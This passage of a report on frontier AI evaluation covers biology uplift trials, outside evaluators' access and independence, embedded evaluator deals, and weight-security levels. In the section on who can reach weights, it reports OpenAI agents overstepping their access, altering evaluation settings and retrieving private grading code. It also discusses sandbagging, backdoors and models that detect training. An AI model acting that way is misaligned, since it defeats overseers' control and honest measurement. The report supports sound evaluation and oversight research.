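The model doubles the success rate in each of the first three rows, but detecting the doubling in the third row takes nearly 30 times as many people as in the first. When almost everyone fails, each group produces only a handful of successes, so a few lucky people can hide a real doubling or produce a false one. Tests of really dangerous tasks usually have this problem because the tasks are hard.

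Scoring partial progress gives researchers more information from each participant, which makes smaller trials workable. But an improvement in the early steps is dangerous only if people can also complete the later ones.

### What the trials of 2025 and 2026 found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far, which the research organisation Active Site ran with novices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a study for the company Scale AI and the non-profit SecureBio that tested novices on computer-based problems. AISI has published a result on writing laboratory instructions, and Anthropic has run several trials on its own models.

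| Trial | Participants | Task | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work modelling the production of a virus, over 8 weeks | Mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 5.2% finished with models and 6.6% without; ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24–2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Eight sets of biology problems, up to 13 hours for the longest | Several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%; odds ratio 4.16 (2.63–6.87) |
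| AISI, 2025 | Non-experts | Writing instructions for recovering a virus | Frontier models | Odds of workable instructions 4.7 times as high (2.8–7.9) |
| Anthropic's 2025 trial | Groups of 8–10 | Drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon, up to 2 days | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Score ratio 2.5 for Opus 4 (significant) and 1.7 for Sonnet 4 (not significant) |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 28 biologists with PhD-level training | Writing instructions for recovering a virus, 16 hours | Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 | 4.3 critical failures on average with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 |

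#### Active Site's laboratory trial

Before the trial, there was good reason to expect a large effect. One of the trial's authors recalls that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). But nobody knew whether such a model could help a beginner in the lab.

The participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and trained them only in safety and, for four hours, in how to use language models. The models had no safety classifiers (the filters that block dangerous exchanges), so the trial measured the models' ability more than what users could get from the protected product. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

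Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone. The formula above gives an uplift of −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from about −9 to +6. The interval is rough because so few people succeeded.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, which would have required about 75 people per group. The tasks were much harder than expected. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is therefore weak evidence against a modest uplift, although it does count against a very large one.

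The secondary results lean towards some benefit. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without models, but the difference just missed statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the model group. Using a statistical model chosen after the trial to combine all the tasks, the researchers estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

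The participants' records suggest why the benefit wasn't larger. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners couldn't always spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. A practised user might have benefited more from the same models, so Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

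#### Trials on a computer

The computer-based results are much larger. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures). Accuracy was 5% without models and 17% with them, so novices with models were right about three and a half times as often, which is still a big effect.

It also held across seven of the eight sets of problems. The exception was a task for which the researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper. Models may therefore help most with finding the right information, and less once people have it.

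The design is weaker than Active Site's. Ten participants alternated between the two conditions in a fixed rather than random order, and some participants found a few of the questions online. Novices with models beat experts on three of four question sets, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no models. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. This is more worrying for a release decision, because a trial with people who have little practice with a model can understate what they would achieve once they learned when to rely on it.

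Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and they conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. AISI's seven-hour figure measures something different. AISI's experts were trying to get answers that the companies had specifically tried to block, whereas many of Zhang and colleagues' questions were ordinary test questions that a student might ask. Participants who didn't mention a safeguard may never have met one. Both results can be true if safeguards stop the most obviously dangerous requests but let much of the surrounding science through.

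*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review comparing these studies, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. If so, trials with novices leave out the people whom a release would help most.

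AISI's evidence makes the contrast between computer and laboratory work less clear. AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link. Neither AISI nor Hong and colleagues randomly assigned people to heavy or light use, so keener participants may simply have used the model more.

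#### Trials by developers

Until recently, few developers published trials. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one from Anthropic and none from six other companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, although Vaccaro and colleagues list older ones from Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic's trial compared people who had only basic internet resources with people who also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded their plans.

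Such trials are noisy with 8 to 10 people in a group. Vaccaro and colleagues list a ratio of 2.1 from the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.5 for the same model in the later trial. Only the first was statistically significant. A company with a threshold of 2 could have reached opposite conclusions about the model, depending on which trial it used.

To test Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic recruited biologists without weapons expertise to write instructions for a procedure. Graders checked the instructions for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 failures would count as notable. The 12 biologists using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, significantly better than the six with only the internet, and nobody produced complete instructions. The model averaged 4.0 in five runs on its own, so the biologists don't seem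 to have added much to what it could already do.

The comparison with earlier models is less certain. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, compared with 5.6 for an earlier group using Opus 4.5. The earlier group had the same working time, but over four days instead of three. Small groups and changed conditions can easily produce a difference of one failure, so it is hard to infer a trend between models.

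In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to draft plans for a biological catastrophe. Graders found technical gaps in even the best plans and noted that the model sometimes elaborated on unworkable ideas without challenging them. They judged the results similar to those from earlier models.

Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. This keeps the baseline from rising with each release, but it doesn't measure what one more model adds to those already on the market, which critics want to know. A company could report both comparisons if it added another control group.

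### Stand-in tasks and replaced models

Like tests of the model alone, trials with people have to use substitute tasks. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they split the work into tasks that participants didn't have to combine. Anthropic's biologists wrote instructions that no one had to carry out. A trial could understate the danger if the model helps most with the omitted parts, or overstate it if those parts would stop nearly everyone.

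Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring tasks on features such as complexity, required expertise and duration, then testing whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones before relying on it as a substitute. As an example standard, they propose that the substitute should explain at least 25% of the variation in results on the similar tasks. Researchers can't check whether the prediction holds for the last step, from the most realistic safe task to the real one.

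Uplift on one stage also doesn't translate directly into harm. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people would change if a repeat of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift. They expected it to double. This is only a judgement, but it gives a decision-maker some idea of what size of effect to look for. Active Site's interval ends at 2.62, which makes a fivefold uplift from mid-2025 models unlikely on those tasks but doesn't rule out a doubling. To claim that its model gives no meaningful uplift, a company should set a maximum acceptable effect beforehand and show that the whole interval falls below it, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend.

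Trials are also slow. Active Site finished its sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the sessions, and the researchers gave participants access to them as they came out. Anthropic's trials are quicker, but it ran the Mythos Preview trials on an early version of the model and relied on automated tests to show that the released version was similar. It published those results in April and released Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 still fell short of its threshold for help with new kinds of weapon, but called this a much less clear judgement than for previous models, and the April results could not settle the question.

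Expert ratings are a faster substitute. More than a dozen specialists worked with Mythos Preview, and their median rating was 2 out of 4, meaning it gave useful, specific help that saved an expert time. Only two biology specialists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. But according to Anthropic, one specialist warned that people may find a model most helpful in the fields they know least because they can't spot its mistakes there.

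Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores, so that companies run trials only as spot checks or when the prediction passes a set limit. This would suit the pace of releases much better, but there is too little data to do it well yet. Their review of published studies contains only nine uplift ratios, from four kinds of task. Active Site's result is another reason for caution, because models that outscored experts on written tests gave beginners only modest help in the laboratory. Until more trials have been done, a company could run one on its current model before the next is ready, then use benchmark and expert results to judge how much the new model differs. If the new model is clearly stronger at the tasks where people got stuck in the trial, that trial shouldn't count as evidence that the new model is safe to release.

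## What access, time and independence the evaluator needs

Many of the tests described so far need something only the company can supply, such as a helpful-only model, permission to fine-tune, or the full text of the model's reasoning. The evaluator also needs enough time to use this access and the freedom to publish unwelcome results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts what a company can provide into access to the model, information about it, and time.

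### Access to the model

An evaluator with no access before release has to test the commercial product with its safeguards in place, too late to affect the release decision. The product's request limits may also keep the evaluator's sample too small. Charnock and colleagues divide pre-release access into three levels of depth.

| Depth | What the evaluator can do | What this helps detect | What it exposes |
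|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read answers. At best, also use a helpful-only model and versions from earlier in training, read the raw reasoning, and switch off filters | Dangerous answers, jailbreaks, and refusals that look like inability | Little about how the model is built, but a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan an attack |
| Grey-box | Also fine-tune on chosen data, change how the model picks each token, and see its token probabilities, some of its internal activity and the filters' verdicts | Abilities that prompting misses, and more exact success rates | Clues to the model's size and design, and records of what gets past the safeguards |
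| White-box | Also read and change all internal activity, decide what fine-tuning rewards, and test the filters separately | Concealed behaviour that no ordinary request brings out | Enough detail to reconstruct parts of the model and, at worst, its weights |

"Black-box access" can mean using the ordinary product a week before release, or using a helpful-only model with the filters off and its reasoning visible. If an evaluator reports only "black-box access", readers can't tell which kind it had.

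The token probabilities that come with grey-box access can replace a great deal of sampling. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a particular dangerous answer. An evaluator who can only read answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. With the probabilities, the evaluator can feed in the answer and calculate its chance directly:

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2) × … × P(token n),

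where each probability takes account of the text before it. One pass through the model is enough. The evaluator must already have the answer written out, though, and the calculation ignores every other wording that would be just as useful to an attacker. It therefore works best for short answers and multiple-choice questions.

For tests of dangerous capabilities, permission to fine-tune is probably worth more than the probabilities, since fine-tuning worked best against planted sandbagging.

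The argument for deeper access is that some problems may show up only inside the model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to uncover latent risks. A backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves, is very hard to find by sending the model requests, even for someone who has seen all the training data. Most of the evidence for white-box methods, which examine a model's internals, comes from open models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried these methods on a closed model.

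### Information about the model

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information and describe minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure of each. The table shows the minimal and comprehensive levels.

| Kind | Minimal | Comprehensive | Use to the evaluator | Harm if it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Excluded sources, and dual-use topics left in | The make-up of the data, how the company chose it, and controlled searches of it | Predicting what the model may have learned | Rivals copy the company's methods |
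| Deployment set-up | The standing instructions and available tools | The design of the scaffold | Telling a lack of ability from an instruction not to answer | Rivals or attackers learn how the system works |
| Internal results | Statements about the company's tests, including conflicting results | Full reports and transcripts | Checking claims and finding weak tests | Hazardous details, for example about pathogens |
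| Safeguards | A list of safeguards and known weaknesses | Filter thresholds, refusal training data and rules on staff access | Aiming tests at likely gaps | Attackers learn where the gaps are |

OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. Such a statement is better than nothing, but it shares very little, and the company decides what counts as a contradiction. Full reports of internal tests would let an evaluator notice, for instance, that a company had published only the scores it obtained with safeguards switched on.

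METR had considerably more access for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assessed part of a risk report by Anthropic. METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions. An evaluator can compare such answers with one another and with the documents, but needs deeper access to check them against the company's original records.

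### Twenty business days

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits the companies that sign it to giving outside evaluators adequate access, information and time. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and most testing methods.

Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week for testing in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues, and Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week for Sonnet 4.5. The institute's sabotage tests of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, took three working days.

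With one to three weeks, evaluators can run the tests they already have and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or repeat runs that went wrong. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI warned it of a possible bug after eight days, which would have been too late for an evaluator with only a week. Even the Code's four weeks would be too short for some work, such as Active Site's laboratory trial with novices, which needed eight weeks of sessions.

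Apart from the delay, developers have a reasonable objection to longer tests. They keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so evaluators who start four weeks early may test something noticeably different from the product. *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a partial solution, in which evaluators would do most of their work on a "proxy" model that is available earlier and similar to the final one, though nobody had worked out how to define "similar". A company could let them repeat a small set of tests on the final version, which would at least catch large changes.

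Deeper access can partly compensate for limited time. With token probabilities, evaluators can get a precise result from fewer runs, and good documentation saves them from having to find things out for themselves. But they need time to read it, so a thousand pages delivered with three days left would be of little use.

### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues combine the three kinds of provision into access levels, each of which includes everything in the one below.

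| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, with a helpful-only version, raw reasoning and filters that the evaluator can switch off | Adds fine-tuning, control over sampling, token probabilities and filter verdicts | Adds full internal activity, custom training goals and direct access to the filters |
| Information | Minimal, but with more detail on safeguards | Adds detailed test methods and settings | Adds the make-up of the training data, the scaffold's design and full internal reports |
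| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Term in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

The Code requires "appropriate" access without defining it, but lists the three terms in the table as standards that could qualify. Charnock and colleagues matched those terms to the access levels through their own interpretation. For example, the Code calls for giving outside evaluators who monitor a model after release access to its least protected version and its reasoning. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should get the same access before release, since the cost and security risk are similar. They also warn that following best practice may not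 be enough to comply with the Code.

The tests of Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 would not meet AL1's time requirement, so AL1 is more demanding than the words "minimal information" and "black-box" suggest. Charnock and colleagues still think AL2 is clearly within reach, because companies have already provided most of its parts at least once. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their filters and details of known weaknesses.

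By the paper's criterion, a test that decides whether a model may be released calls for AL3. For hacking and biology, AL2 would probably provide most of the benefit, because it includes fine-tuning, which has been more reliable against sandbagging than the probes and added noise that need AL3. AL3 makes more sense if the worry is a backdoor, or a model that can tell when it is in training.

A contract should list each item of access, because the labels are not yet precise enough to use on their own. Hurel and colleagues adopted the same three levels in their report for RUSI, but they place raw reasoning and the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues include both in AL1. A company could therefore promise "AL1 access" and withhold the reasoning without obviously breaking its word.

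### AEF-1 and METR's pilot with four companies

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, under its terms evaluators should get enough technical access to assess the property they are testing and, where relevant, the system prompt, information about training, earlier internal results and known weaknesses. If users will be able to fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to as well. Evaluators also need independence, because deep access is of limited use if they are afraid to report what they find. Agreed minimum terms help with this, since an evaluator who has to negotiate every engagement from scratch may hesitate to ask for much.

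METR was an early adopter of AEF-1, in a pilot that began in February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents at work inside these companies could escape human control. Its subject was the companies' internal use of AI, so it was not a test of any one product before launch. But METR describes the process in unusual detail:

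1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to a wide range of non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made minor edits in response to their comments.

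No company had the right to approve the public report. This was an improvement, since METR previously had to submit some of its reports for approval. The assessment window lasted four weeks, about as long as the Code's 20 business days.

A company could also leave the pilot without any announcement until it approved the disclosure of its information. Readers of the report can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out, and a company with alarming results would have had the strongest reason to drop out. Companies that stayed could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted this only where it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

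METR also admitted that it held back to protect its working relationships. It challenged relatively few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and in some cases left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions and says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. It held back without being told to because it needed the companies' cooperation for the next assessment, so removing their veto would not remove this pressure.

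### Five conditions for evaluators inside companies

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask for at least the following:

1. The evaluator has full editorial control and discloses conflicts of interest. The company doesn't own or govern it, has no other significant business with it, and never makes payment depend on the findings.
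2. The company brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak directly to the board. The company may request redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or customers' privacy.
4. The company can't retaliate against an evaluator for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing or by cutting off its money.
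5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Customers' sensitive data can be an exception.

METR's pilot would fail the third condition, because companies could redact anything non-public and withdraw without announcing it. The fourth condition addresses the financial part of the pressure METR described. It is the hardest to satisfy, because a company that dislikes an evaluator's findings can choose a different evaluator the next year.

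The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the field's best-known researchers, and the heads of several evaluation organisations, who would gain from more access and steadier funding. Their interest is a reason to examine the details critically, but the conditions on ownership and payment would restrict evaluators as well as companies.

### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced arrangements of this kind. Anthropic said on the same day as the letter that it would begin with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

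*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic is paying Accenture for the evaluation, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that an evaluator needs independence, including financial independence from the company it evaluates. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but it makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Whether it meets that financial requirement therefore depends on what other business it does with Anthropic.

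The October update also announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access, and that Anthropic was working with SecureBio. The METR team has six people, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Under the terms quoted by Syzov (2026) in a Ukrainian report for InternetUA, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

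The terms of METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report changed quickly between the first and the second. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, was based only on the internal version of the report. It was written under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything, though Anthropic did neither. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) was published on 5 November. For this review, METR had extensive other non-public data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question had been low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had deep access and publicly disagreed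 with Anthropic on a point that matters to Anthropic's safety policy, which is better evidence of independence than the wording of a contract.

Evelyn Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. One reason for doubt is that the evaluators have limited power. METR works inside Anthropic by agreement. It can't stop a release, and its main influence comes from what it publishes. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for an authority that can impose penalties.

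Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to any reliance on evaluators' private judgement. She thinks the science of whether people could lose control of AI is so immature that companies don't yet make standardised claims an outsider could cleanly verify. Researchers can't develop standards for such claims if they see only an evaluator's verdict. This objection is weaker for hacking and biology, where evaluators have established tests and publishing all the evidence could help attackers.

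### OpenAI's arrangements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. The programme that followed in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four evaluators:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its working conditions and their limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.
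- Transluce has people on site for six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within the agreed access.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

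In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Evaluators get "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

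That last rule has a sensible purpose, since an employee can be mistaken, but it gives the company some control over evidence from the people most likely to know about a problem. Anthropic's terms seem better on access. It is too early to compare the results, but Apollo already says that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which may leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

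OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they will reveal little about how much a model could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's work with SecureBio and Accenture is more relevant to that question. For now, a company with embedded evaluators may still need separate tests of dangerous capabilities before releasing a model.

### The developers' concerns and safer ways to give access

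The Frontier Model Forum (2025) holds that developers may bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. This flexibility makes sense for a minor update, but when a release depends on the outcome, it lets the company being assessed decide how thorough the assessment is.

Outside evaluations place a burden on developers, whose staff have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, often in the busy weeks before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. Evaluators who work for several companies could also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

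The greater danger is theft. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks from evaluator access, including tampering with a model and access that continues after the job ends. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models and run up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

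A controlled interface removes much of this risk. The evaluator sends instructions to the company's servers, which run the test and return only the permitted results, so even some white-box work is possible without the weights leaving those servers. The company can log every action and make accounts expire automatically. But logging could also show the company the test questions, and it could then train its next model on them. The UK institute has therefore suggested that companies guarantee not to log its tests.

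Secure enclaves could protect both the company's model and the evaluator's questions. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer that runs a program on data from two parties without showing either party the other's data. Only the test score would come out. In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined demonstrated a test of this kind with Anthropic and the UK institute, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The secure calculation took just over a minute, but it used GPT-2, a 2019 model, and five rows of data. Google DeepMind has since taken part in a trial with a much more recent model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in which the company could not see the evaluator's questions. The partners published the method but no score. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient and easier to run before companies can rely on them at scale. The tools also suit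 a fixed list of questions better than METR's procedure, in which people read failed runs and change the set-up.

On-site work is more practical for that kind of test. Six evaluators on company laptops add fairly little to the risk of theft, because they work under the same security controls as a much larger group of employees. An evaluator who takes a copy of the weights off-site creates a second place to steal them from, and a small non-profit is unlikely to guard it as well as the developer can. Remote access avoids the second copy, but anyone who steals the evaluator's login may be able to use a helpful-only model until the company notices.

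## What weight security means and how its levels are defined

Weight security means controlling who can copy or change a model's weights, and finding out if anyone does so without permission. Outside evaluators account for only a small part of the risk of theft, because many other people and programs work close to the weights every day.

### Using, copying and altering a model

A company can cut off customers of a hosted model because they never have the weights, but it can't recall a stolen copy of them. If someone alters the weights, the company no longer knows how its model will behave. An intruder or a dishonest employee could, for example, train a backdoor into it. Any earlier test results would then describe only the unaltered model. A policy framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June counts both theft and malicious modification of weights as critical safety incidents.

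*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access Anthropic had given a contractor. This happened on the day the model's limited release began. Withdrawing the access is enough to stop this kind of unauthorised use.

Someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model to imitate it, a technique called distillation. RAND counts this as an attack on the weights, even though the attacker never accesses the files that store them.

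### Who and what can reach the weights

A company's models run in several places, including training clusters, research machines, internal tools and public services, and sometimes on another organisation's computers. Each place has its own staff and suppliers.

| Who or what | Why they are close to the weights | What they might be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | They fine-tune models and study their internals | Use, alter and sometimes copy |
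| Infrastructure and security staff | They run the storage, the machines and the encryption keys | Copy or alter, even if they never use the model |
| Cloud and data-centre suppliers | They own or maintain the machines | Reach the hardware while the model is running |
| Chip and software suppliers | The company runs their products next to the weights | Create an opening for someone else, through a flaw or a hidden change |
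| Partners that host the model | They run it for their own staff or customers | Copy or alter, if they hold the files |
| Outside evaluators | They test the model | Use, and sometimes fine-tune or examine the internals |
| AI agents | They write code and run experiments on internal machines | Whatever their accounts and tools allow |

Anyone who takes over one of these accounts gets the same access, so a stolen password can be as dangerous as a dishonest employee.

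Agents belong on the list because they can do things nobody asked them to do. On 19 July 2026, five OpenAI agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private code for grading it, according to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quoted in November. The agents reached internal systems they were not supposed to control, as an intruder or a dishonest employee might, though this is not evidence that agents can steal weights.

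Some of a company's internal agents and models are also riskier than anything it sells. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions versions without safeguards and models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. It recommends that companies keep an inventory of all their internal models and protect the riskiest ones more strongly.

Companies and security specialists have begun to plan for this. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by "insiders (both human and AI)". For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should work on. Detailed permissions for AI agents came third in importance.

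### RAND's attackers and attack vectors

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the usual source for describing weight security. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It leaves out protecting a model from alteration, which requires some of the same measures.

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, taking over accounts, breaking the access-control system and bypassing it. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as distillation. The other four are eavesdropping or reaching a disconnected network; physical entry; attacks through suppliers; and bribing, blackmailing or planting staff. RAND found evidence of real attacks using the vast majority of the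 38 vectors. Strong protection in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights if an attacker bribes a technician.

RAND then divides attackers into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to their money, skill, staff and existing access. Each grade can do everything the grades below it can. For each vector, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation by each grade was to succeed against an average technology company with only basic protection. RAND generally placed the defence against a vector in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1.

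Eight attack vectors scored 1 for the three lowest attacker grades and higher for OC4 or OC5. A company could reasonably ignore those eight only if it were worried about criminals and not foreign governments.

The scores are rough averages of expert opinion. Experts mostly agreed about weaker attackers but differed much more about governments, whose best operations are secret. RAND thinks its scores may be too low because of that secrecy. Each score describes a single operation, so the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds is higher.

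### What changes from SL1 to SL5

Each security level should stop the attackers in the matching grade, and includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Access controls and logs, multi-factor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
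| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Dedicated machines for weights, interfaces that make copying hard, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the model is running, tests of staff integrity |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret material |

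The move from SL2 to SL3 matters because SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 limits how many copies of the weights exist and how many people can reach them. A single forgotten copy on a poorly protected server could make the company's other precautions useless.

Most staff can send the model requests, take measurements or fine-tune it without reading the full weight file, so a company can give them software that does these jobs but can't export the weights. Sensitive operations require a second person's approval, so a thief must deceive or corrupt two people instead of one.

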